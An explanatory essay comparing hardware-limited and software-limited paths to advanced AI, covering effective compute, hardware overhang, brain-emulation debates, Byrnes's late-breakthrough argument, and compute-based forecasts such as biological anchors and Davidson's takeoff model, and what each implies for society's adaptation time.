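# Hardware-Driven and Software-Driven AI Progress: Which Is Likelier to Come First, and How Much Time Society Would Have to Adapt

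## What hardware-driven and software-driven progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve through both hardware and software progress. Hardware progress means more, faster or cheaper chips, and the data centres that house and power them. Software progress means better algorithms, data, training methods and surrounding code, which raise what an AI system can do on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They count training data as software, though some other researchers treat it as a third input.

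New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out, while a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately. This difference would matter a great deal if developers came close to building AI that matches human experts at most intellectual work. If chips were the scarce input at that point, AI could improve no faster than chip production allowed. If software were the scarce input, developers might already have enough chips for one discovery to cause a jump in capability. Society would have very different amounts of adaptation time in the two cases. Adaptation time is the period between a credible sign that a capability is coming and its wide availability, when people can put protective measures in place.

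### Training compute and running compute

AI researchers call computing power "compute" and measure amounts of it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, chips adjust those numbers while processing an enormous collection of text, images or other examples.

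Training compute is the computation a developer uses once, to create a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common approximation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of data. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion pieces of data, would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

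Running compute is the computation a model uses each time someone runs it. For most of the past decade it mattered mostly for cost, because better capabilities came from bigger training runs. Bengio and colleagues describe how this has changed with "reasoning systems", which work through intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems when they have more compute. Developers also need research compute for experiments that test new ideas. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development.

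The same chips can often do all of these jobs, which complicates any claim that "the hardware already exists". A developer that has just finished a months-long training run can switch its chips to running copies of the new model. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises the possibility that if compute for building AI is the bottleneck, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware to run the result. But a model might instead use so much compute on each task that its developer could run only a few copies at first.

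### Effective compute

Hardware is fairly easy to count. Researchers measure software progress by how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount, so a method that gets the same result with half the compute is twice as efficient.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this test to image recognition. They took as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, and found that by 2019 a newer design could reach it with one forty-fourth of the training compute. They also observed that gains in hardware and gains in algorithms multiply. Twice the compute, used twice as efficiently, does the work of four times the compute. This gives the quantity that much of the later debate relies on, effective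 compute:

E = H × A

H is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, with both set to 1 at some starting date. E is effective compute, the amount a developer would need to get the same result with the methods of the starting date. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute available to the largest training experiments grew by a factor of about 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew by a factor of 300,000, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 25.

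Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If hardware progress multiplies effective compute by 5 each year and software progress multiplies it by 3, together they multiply it by 15. The wait is then log 1,000 divided by log 15, or about 2.6 years.

| What improves | Growth in effective compute | Time until the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|
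| Hardware and software together | 15 times a year | about 2.6 years |
| Hardware alone | 5 times a year | about 4.3 years |
| Software, in a single thousandfold advance | 1,000 times in one step | at once |

In the first row, hardware has grown about 61-fold and software about 16.5-fold by the time the capability arrives, so anyone who knew roughly where the threshold lay could see the capability coming. In the last row, the chips are the same before and after the discovery, so tracking chip sales and data-centre construction would not help anyone anticipate it. "At once" is a slight exaggeration, because someone still has to train the new model, but nobody has to wait for new hardware. The invented growth rates are close to real ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency roughly two-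 to sixfold.

The formula is useful for bookkeeping, but one side of the debate rejects an assumption behind it. Saying that a capability needs "1,000 times today's effective compute" assumes that today's methods would produce it if they had 1,000 times the compute. That may be true, but if the capability depends on an idea nobody has had yet, no increase in H will be enough.

A has narrower problems as well. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match an old result, so their method misses anything that no older system could do, and they thought such new capabilities were probably the larger part of progress. The research institute Epoch AI (2025), whose *GATE* model of AI's economic effects uses effective compute as its central input, acknowledges that the concept reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores how gains vary with the scale of computation. That variation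 may be large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that about a decade of algorithmic progress could amount to only a twentyfold gain for small models, against an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. If they are right, part of what looks like software progress appears only when there is enough hardware to use it, and H and A are not really separate.

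### Two meanings of "hardware comes first"

People who say that hardware will come first can mean nearly opposite things.

People who call AI progress hardware-driven may mean that growth in hardware sets the pace. In that case, developers already know roughly what to build, or can work it out as they go, and capability rises each time they can afford more compute. Progress is gradual because chips are produced gradually.

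"Hardware comes first" may also mean that hardware becomes abundant before the software exists. Chips accumulate in data centres, doing other work, while researchers look for the missing method. When somebody finds it, there is far more hardware than the first system needs, and capability may jump. "Software comes first" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the software is finished before the chips to run it are affordable, in which case progress is gradual, or that a software breakthrough outpaces everything else.

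Even in careful writing, these terms can confuse a newcomer, because the people who think hardware is decisive are the ones who expect it to be scarce. In Sandberg (2010), *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about explosive growth in machine intelligence, someone "on the hardware side" expects the first human-level AI to use nearly all the compute its builders can afford. Someone "on the software side" thinks software is decisive and expects hardware to be much better than it needs to be by then.

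The distinction is clearer when it is based on which input is scarce when the capability arrives. A period is hardware-limited if the software is known or within reach but affordable compute is scarce. It is software-limited if compute is plentiful but developers don't know how to use it to produce the capability. Which input grew faster in earlier years doesn't determine which is scarce, because software could improve quickly for a decade and still be the missing input at the end.

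In the invented example, suppose there is a software-limited period in which software stalls for two years while hardware keeps growing 5 times a year, and the thousandfold advance then arrives. Physical compute has grown 25 times, so effective compute jumps to 25,000 times its starting level, or 25 times what the capability needs. That surplus is the basic idea behind a hardware overhang, a stock of existing hardware that could run many powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists.

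The standard definition of "hardware overhang" comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The term describes a situation in which "large quantities of computing hardware can be diverted to running powerful AI systems" once developers have the software. Soon after the first powerful system exists, there are probably a great many of them. AI Impacts contrasts this with software that arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, in which case the first powerful AI would be costly and would stay rare for a while.

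For example, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an online analysis of chess programs, found that the modern program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a 486 processor from 1994. So hardware good enough for champion-level chess existed three years before the match, but nobody knew how to use it that well. The example may not carry over to today's AI, because the same analysis found that chess programs built on neural networks, the technology behind current AI models, perform worse on slow hardware than classical programs like Stockfish.

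Sources use the term "overhang" somewhat differently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry on a community website about reasoning and AI, emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently. *Measuring hardware overhang* emphasizes that a system takes a lot of computing power to build but little to run. In this second sense, AI's arrival can be limited by hardware and still come with an overhang, because chips may be scarce until a huge training run ends and then plentiful for running the resulting model. On the hardware side, Sandberg expects little spare computing power for extra copies, but that expectation is safe only if running the finished model takes up most of the chips its developer can get.

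### Three views and the questions that divide them

There are three main views on which course is likelier. One, which Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, is that if software turns out to be the hard part, hardware would already be abundant by the time a late breakthrough came. Another is that progress depends mainly on computing power, so that capabilities arrive roughly when developers can afford the computing power they require, and software advances mostly follow the growth of hardware. The newest is that AI systems will take over AI research and improve software so quickly that capabilities grow faster than the supply of chips.

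Chan and colleagues take this last possibility seriously and call it a software-driven intelligence explosion. Progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems do still better research, without added hardware. As in the late-breakthrough view, capability could rise very fast on existing chips. But Shulman and Sandberg's scenario depends on software progress having been slow for a long time, while this one depends on it becoming extremely fast.

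Much of the disagreement is about facts. The late-breakthrough view requires enough hardware to run many copies of very capable AI when the breakthrough comes. Researchers can at least try to estimate whether today's hardware would already be enough. The view also requires a missing idea that more compute cannot replace. The view that computing power sets the pace is more plausible if capability rises steadily with compute, and more plausible still if software gains themselves depend on larger hardware, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

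The main question for the automated-research view is whether research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers need compute for their experiments just as human ones do, and ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the answer depends heavily on how easily research labour can substitute for compute. If it can do so easily, a software-only explosion looks at least possible. If it can't, a fixed supply of chips limits how much useful research gets done, however many AI researchers there are. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the experiments that find software improvements must grow along with the largest training runs, or whether small ones are enough.

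## The view that a late software breakthrough would find abundant hardware

Well-known forecasts of human-level AI by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the computer scientist Vernor Vinge started from hardware alone. Shulman and Sandberg reduced their versions of the argument to two premises. The first is that if computer hardware keeps improving exponentially, processing power beyond that of the human brain will be inexpensive within several decades. The second is that once it is, somebody will probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI within another two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI should arrive before 2060.

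Sandberg calls this the "hardware argument" in *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of the talk he and Shulman gave in reply to it. He finds the first premise quite plausible. It extends Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter usually dispute the second premise, because people could have a very fast computer without knowing how to make it think.

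Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the critics' point is less reassuring than it seems, even though it pushes human-level AI further into the future. Chips would keep improving while researchers looked for the software, so the longer the search took, the more hardware would be available to run the software once they found it.

### Why the software might come last

The evidence in *Why early singularities are softer* is a rough comparison of inputs and results. Between 1970 and 2010, hardware capacity grew about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence improved far less. Better hardware helped in some areas, including chess, text processing and computer vision, though software improvements often seemed to bring bigger jumps.

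Sandberg's explanation is that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that people must take one after another. The necessary ideas are rare. Some of the work doesn't go faster with more people, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten. Experiments also take time to design and run, and the next step often has to wait for the results. If all this is right, progress should be slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable.

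Economists who study research make a more general version of this point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two teams who independently write the same paper produce hardly more than one team would. Extra researchers speed up research only to the extent that they can divide it into different useful tasks, work on those tasks at the same time, and combine the results.

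The historical comparison is weaker than the explanation. Researchers have no agreed unit of machine intelligence, so it is hard to say how much improvement a billionfold increase in hardware should have produced. The comparison also stops just before the modern wave of neural networks, and Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018 make hardware look like the much larger input. Neither comparison is conclusive, because another capability could still depend on an idea that nobody has had, even while researchers make steady gains on tasks they already know how to approach.

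### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg's argument has two halves, depending on how hard the software turns out to be.

If the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the compute its builders can afford. AI may still improve itself after that, but at first it can't grow faster than hardware does.

If the software is hard to develop, the first system will need only a small share of the available chips, so its developer can immediately run many copies, or a larger or faster version.

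If one copy of the system needs a tenth of all suitable hardware, the world can run ten copies, and ten extra researchers would make little difference to a field that employs many thousands. If one copy needs a millionth, the world can run a million, which is more researchers than the field employs.

Suppose that suitable hardware grows 3.3-fold each year and software doesn't improve. Going from ten copies to a million then requires 100,000 times as much hardware, which takes about 9.6 years (log 100,000 / log 3.3). In the first outcome, society has human-level AI throughout those 9.6 years, and the number of copies grows slowly. In the second, the software arrives only at the end of the 9.6 years, and a million copies become possible at once.

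| Time between having hardware for ten copies and having the software | Copies the hardware can run when the software arrives |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| 2 years | about 110 |
| 5 years | about 3,900 |
| 9.6 years | about 1 million |

The assumption that software doesn't improve matters more in the first outcome than in the second. If developers also cut the compute needed to run the system to a third of the previous year's level each year, the number of copies grows 9.9-fold annually, and going from ten copies to a million takes only about five years. The increase after an early arrival would then still be gradual, but faster than chip production alone would allow.

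*Why early singularities are softer* concludes from the two halves of its argument that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly smooth transition, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thinks it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

That last claim depends on what "late" means. The table counts from the date when hardware becomes sufficient, which nobody knows. Human-level AI could arrive in 2070 because it needs far more compute than a human brain does. Developers would then have been short of hardware all along, so the arrival would be smooth despite the late date. The same would be true if hardware stopped improving for a long time. Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion is better read as a claim about how long software lags behind the hardware it needs, whatever the date.

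Sandberg worries about the sharp case partly because people would have no reason to prepare for it. Years of disappointing results would persuade most groups that nothing was coming, and they would have little incentive to build and maintain protections against an event that looked unlikely. The first developers to succeed would also have a strong advantage over everyone else, which would tempt them to compromise on safety. He considers whether removing the software limits sooner would help, so that AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce, but notes that somebody would already have done this if it were easy.

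### Many copies or fast copies

Spare hardware can also make AI run faster. In an extended abstract, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lists reasons to expect AI design to advance quickly after the first human-level systems (Salamon, 2011). The first is that people can move software to faster hardware, whereas a biological brain runs at a fixed rate. If software is the bottleneck, then by the time it exists there may be enough hardware to run AI at far more than human speed. The second is that people can copy software.

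For example, a developer with hardware for a million human-speed copies might instead run 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed, if the design allowed it. Each copy would do a year's thinking in less than four days.

This choice matters because the serial bottlenecks apply after the breakthrough as well as before it. If ten times as many human researchers can't do ten years' work in one, it isn't obvious that ten times as many AI researchers can. Someone who expects AI to be late because insights come one at a time should be cautious about how much a million copies would speed up further insights. Faster copies would partly solve the problem by completing a chain of reasoning sooner, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

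The objection applies mainly to research, and particularly to research that is hard to divide. A million new workers could have large effects in other work on the day they became available, because people already divide jobs like writing ordinary software, looking for security flaws and answering customers' questions among very large numbers of workers.

### Brain emulation and the component that comes last

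The argument is easier to see with whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would reproduce a particular person's mind by simulating their brain on a computer. Emulation would need finely detailed brain scans, models of how each kind of brain cell behaves, and computers powerful enough to run the simulation.

If computing power is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, researchers will have their scans and models ready and will be waiting for the price of computing to fall. The economist James Miller described this scenario in *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008), part of an online debate about how abruptly machine intelligence might arrive. A group with $300 million would rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand off-peak hours rather than buy a $300 million computer. That would be enough to prove that its emulation worked, though the emulation might think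 at only a tenth of human speed. Everybody would then know, years in advance, that emulations were going to become cheap enough to change the economy.

Suppose instead that the cell models come last, when scans are already on file and data centres are full of chips doing other work. The first successful emulation would then quickly be followed by as many copies as the chips could run. This is why *Why early singularities are softer* recommends emulation only with a warning. Sandberg hoped that emulation might provide an earlier, hardware-limited route to machine intelligence, but if neuroscience turned out to be the limiting factor, emulation would come with a hardware overhang of its own.

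The economist Robin Hanson started that part of the debate with *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in capability). His own scenario was fairly gradual. Once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try it. The leader is probably no more than a year ahead of its closest competitor. Its first emulation is too expensive to be worth selling, and even after the price falls below human wages, it could take months or years for regulators to approve it and for customers to reorganise their work.

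The early stage in Hanson's account is less gradual than it sounds, because he expects developers to easily find "several orders of magnitude" of efficiency gains at first by removing unnecessary detail from the simulation. If that means a thousandfold gain, hardware that could run ten emulations could soon run ten thousand. Even if hardware limits when emulations first arrive, there can be a hardware overhang soon afterwards if the first version is inefficient enough.

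Shulman took up this point in his reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008). When an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, he argued, the leading project can staff itself with copies of its own best people. Its limiting resource is then computing hardware. He described the dynamics with three quantities:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years, and h is the hardware available to the project. The number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run is e, which rises as knowledge accumulates. Under this equation, the project gains knowledge as fast as its emulated researchers can work.

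Shulman concluded that software improvements help in proportion to the hardware available. Doubling the efficiency of emulations gives a project ten more researchers if it has enough hardware to run ten, and a million more if it has enough to run a million. He thought that self-improvement would slow to a crawl with too little hardware, while ten times the hardware needed for steady growth would cause an immediate explosion.

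The equation supports a slightly weaker claim. Multiplying h by ten makes everything happen ten times as fast, so a project that had been doubling its knowledge every year would double it about every five weeks. But more hardware doesn't change whether growth accelerates or fades, which depends on how much efficiency each additional researcher-year brings.

The equation can also be pushed too far. It implies that with 100,000 times the hardware, a doubling that had taken a year would take about five minutes, so it probably leaves something out. One omission is that research is hard to divide up. If research speed grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, for instance, the 100,000-fold increase would make progress about 316 times faster, and the yearly doubling would take a little over a day. That is still extraordinarily fast, but hundreds of times slower than the original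 equation implies.

Hanson disagreed for a different reason. He thought profits from emulation would give the leader no special advantage in making cheaper emulations, because anyone with money could invest in research. Shulman answered that only the leader could turn money into research so cheaply, by renting computers and running its own emulated engineers on them. They never settled this disagreement, which was mostly about how far one project could get ahead of the others. Both views are compatible with either abundant or scarce hardware.

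Neither of them had much formal work to appeal to. Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) still found in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody had formally modelled how smarter agents might produce even smarter ones.

### A new kind of AI that needs very little compute

The most developed recent version of the argument about late software is *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). The argument may seem dated now that developers train AI on enormous clusters of chips and seem to want as many more as they can get, but Byrnes thinks they are working on the wrong kind of AI. He argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on vast amounts of text that now dominate the field, will never be able to carry out large projects entirely on their own, such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. He expects somebody to discover a different approach,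 closer to how the human brain learns, that will lead to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people do in essentially every domain.

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure, and he considers it more or less one general learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a rather small genome. Yet people with the same basic brain design went on to invent farming, science and rocket ships, none of which had much to do with survival on the African savannah. He infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and nobody has yet worked out.

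Byrnes also guesses that a human-level system working at human speed would need only about one consumer gaming chip, even for training. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for LLMs in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²². The largest training runs today use at least 5,000 times that. He expects the world to already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these systems.

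In Shulman and Sandberg's version of the argument, hardware becomes abundant because chips improve for a long time while software stalls. Byrnes argues that the success of LLMs adds to the overhang, because companies are filling data centres with chips to train and run a kind of AI that uses them very inefficiently.

Byrnes also guesses that once the new approach was doing anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. He expects the transition to take between zero and two years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run might go from impressive results to superintelligence within a week. He thinks the discovery itself is "probably" 5 to 25 years away, but stresses that nobody knows.

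This argument does not depend on AI improving itself. As Byrnes reads him, Yudkowsky put more weight than Byrnes does on the idea that human brains and institutions are so inefficient that AI would be much better at AI research. Byrnes thinks the critical change will already have happened by the time AI is that good at research.

An obvious objection is that if such a powerful approach existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but no industry was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases. His comparison with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is more relevant. Many talented people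 have looked for a proof, which would win a million-dollar prize, yet the proof could still turn out to be short.

The brain is good evidence that some algorithm can do what people do, but much weaker evidence about how researchers will find it, since evolution left no record of which parts are useful on their own. Byrnes's case also requires LLMs to fall short, which he asserts in the essay but explicitly declines to defend. In 2025, he thought it would become clear quite soon whether they do. Improvements in LLM-based coding tools have since given some reason to doubt the claim. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer went back to him after being surprised by how capable Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become. If LLMs keep improving until they can carry out the large projects Byrnes has in mind, there may be no late breakthrough.

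### Whether a weaker system would come first

Even if a missing idea exists, discovering it may not produce a sudden jump in capability. In a 2019 online discussion, one critic of the overhang argument pointed out that any AI that takes advantage of abundant hardware should have a slightly worse predecessor. That predecessor would have access to the same hardware but might have weaker algorithms or poorer training data, so it would arrive somewhat earlier and be somewhat less capable. The same would be true of the system before it, so an overhang alone does not mean that capability must jump at some point.

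The critic contrasted this with an AI that breaks into other computers and uses them to break into more. Such an attack either spreads or dies out, so a small improvement in hacking skill could have an enormous effect. Abundant hardware doesn't obviously magnify small improvements in this way.

Another participant replied that the missing insight can itself be the threshold. If the slightly earlier system was built before the insight, its developers didn't know how to use the hardware, so the system couldn't benefit from the overhang. If it was built after the insight, the jump had already happened.

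The reply is correct if researchers find the whole insight at once. Suppose the finished method would let existing chips run a million copies, and it consists of five separate ideas that each cut the compute per copy tenfold. A developer with none of the five could still run ten copies. If researchers found one idea every two years, the number of copies would grow from ten to a million over ten years with no growth in hardware. That is about as gradual as the case in which only chips improve. But if the system did nothing useful until researchers had all five ideas, the number of useful copies would go from zero to a million in one step.

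So how abrupt progress would be depends on whether more compute can make up for a missing idea. Sandberg's serial bottlenecks don't settle this, because a series of rare insights could produce useful systems along the way, or only failures until the last insight arrives. Hanson leaned toward gradual progress for emulation. He expected a few key insights but thought most gains would come from many small improvements.

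Byrnes puts the burden of proof on those who expect a smooth transition. Speed, copying and larger scale would all make an AI more capable, and they are all easy to add once the basic algorithm works. For progress to be slow, the new approach must have some other flaw that is hard to fix, one that lets it impress people but keeps it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that flaw would be. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that LLMs are a poor guide to how such an approach would progress, because any long series of algorithmic improvements they have had comes from their dependence on data and compute.

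The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests in reply that the new approach would start out inefficient. To match top experts, early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses over a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. Developers could also make an unfinished version useful sooner by combining it with LLMs or training it to imitate people. The commenter points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet today's systems took many years of research to develop.

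The commenter also uses AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, to estimate how quickly the new approach would pass through the human range. By this estimate, going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. The commenter expects AI in general to improve more slowly with compute, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase. At that rate, crossing the gap in the Go example, which is about 5.5 standard deviations, would take roughly 40,000 times as much compute.

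On Byrnes's figures, even this wouldn't delay progress for long. If a human-level system takes 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, developers with the largest clusters could multiply its training compute by 5,000 almost immediately. That is more than enough for a 300-fold increase. A 40,000-fold increase would require eight times as much compute as they had, which they could reach in under two years if hardware grew 3.3 times a year.

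If the first working version is instead a thousand times less efficient, it would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest clusters could supply only about five times that. Only a few companies could afford to build it, and they would do so long before anyone could train the same system on a gaming chip. The commenter also expects that, more than a year before superintelligence can be trained on a gaming chip, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

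## The view that computing power sets the pace

The commenter expects a developer with a much bigger cluster to get there first, which fits the broader view that computing power sets the pace. On this view, better algorithms lower the cost of a capability, sometimes by a lot, but researchers find most of them because they have more compute.

The history of the leading models fits this account. OpenAI has historically trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with around 100 times more compute than the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But each generation also had better algorithms and data, so it's unclear from this history alone how much of the improvement came from compute.

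A better test would compare models that differ in little besides compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow uses eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024, and assumes that Meta's methods hardly changed in that time. From these models tmychow derives a rough relationship between compute and test scores, then uses it to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the compute in the main stage of training. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. This is good evidence that extra compute still improves the kind of model developers already build, but it can't show that compute would produce an ability that no such model has yet had.

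### Why software might follow hardware

Progress in algorithms can depend on hardware because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, even if they can come up with the ideas using only a pencil. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so somebody has to test it at increasing scale. Other methods are useless on small computers, and a researcher who had only a small computer would have no reason to keep them.

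Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, which they consider a reason to doubt that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. How developers use their chips also suggests that progress depends on compute. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or running models, according to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. OpenAI could have used those chips to serve more customers, so it presumably valued the experiments highly.

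None of this proves that good algorithms need large experiments. Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. Researchers with plenty of chips will also naturally look for ideas that use a lot of them.

### Whether busy chips rule out an overhang

The same facts support an argument against the late-breakthrough view. Developers already buy as many chips as they can and use them all, so there is no large stock of idle chips that a breakthrough could put to use.

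The argument fails in this simple form. AI Impacts defined a hardware overhang in terms of chips that people can divert, and a developer can divert a busy chip almost as easily as an idle one. If a company found a method far better than anything it had, it would probably stop most of its experiments that week to free their chips.

A better version of the argument starts with why the chips are in use. Developers pay high prices for them because today's software already turns extra compute into extra capability. Thousands of researchers are looking for ways to get more out of the same chips, and companies adopt improvements soon after someone finds them. A new method would cause a jump only if it were far better than everything these researchers have already found. Their search makes a large unexploited gain less likely, provided the industry is searching in roughly the right place. Byrnes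 thinks it isn't, and the fact that data centres are full doesn't count against his view.

### Forecasting from compute

People can measure and price compute, which makes this view useful for forecasting. A forecaster estimates how much compute a capability would take with present methods, then projects how quickly algorithms, chip prices and spending will change. The forecast date is the year when the largest training run reaches the requirement.

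The best-known early attempt to forecast AI progress from computing power is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck, which let her turn a vague question about intelligence into a question about FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation).

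The "anchors" are guesses about the requirement that start from biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. The most demanding anchor is the computation that evolution took to produce human brains. Cotra's middle estimate for it was about 10⁴¹ FLOP with the methods of 2020, a million billion times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest training runs have recently passed. She combined several anchors and gave 10 percent of the weight to the possibility that all of them were far too low. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the report, summarises the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

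The method has held up better than the date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, credits Cotra with foreseeing how far developers would get by scaling up, but says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. It puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A more critical reply, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, argues that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part of the exercise, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

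The critic has a point, because nobody can measure the compute requirement until somebody has met it. If effective compute in the largest training run grows tenfold every two years, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by six years. But if the requirement turns out to be lower than Cotra thought, that only means developers can afford enough compute sooner, not that compute is unimportant.

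Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used a similar method to ask how long the transition would take once it had begun. He measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year if they gave it priority, and that there is enough compute to run all the necessary copies of the AI.

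Davidson splits physical compute into its price and the money spent on it:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that AI at the end point takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI at the starting point, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple calculation that assumes no help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then slows to about 2.5-fold because a developer can't keep increasing the share of the world's chips it devotes to one training run. At the average rate of roughly threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years.

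| Version of Davidson's estimate | Years from 20 percent to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with human investment alone | 8 |
| Fuller model, with human investment alone | about 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI also speeding up research and the economy | about 5 |
| Median of many runs with different inputs | about 3 |

The fuller model adds bottlenecks, which slow the transition, and then partial automation, which speeds it up by more than the bottlenecks slow it. The last row is lower partly because, if human-level AI is fairly easy to build, the gap below it can't be as large as 10,000-fold. The transition takes no more than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

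So a forecaster can believe that compute sets the pace of AI progress and still expect a very fast transition. In some of the fastest runs of Davidson's model, the transition requires hardly any new chips. If the largest training run uses a thousandth of the world's suitable hardware when the transition begins, a developer who could get a tenth of the world's supply would immediately have 100 times as much compute. That would cover two of the four tenfold increases that make up the 10,000-fold gap.

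Davidson's numbers depend on the assumption that the ideas of 2020 would have been sufficient, given enough compute and a few years for experts to experiment with it. His model also leaves out data and the delay between developing and deploying a system. He widened his personal estimate to allow for some of these limits. Its median was still three years, but it ranged from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 at the 90th.

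Growth since then has been faster than the simple calculation assumed. By Bengio and colleagues' estimates, effective compute has recently been growing 10- to 30-fold a year. At those rates, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take only about 2.7 to 4 years, even without help from AI.

### What could slow the growth of compute

Developers are spending as if compute will continue to matter. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but that progress before 2030 could still slow or level off for lack of data or energy. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues named power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

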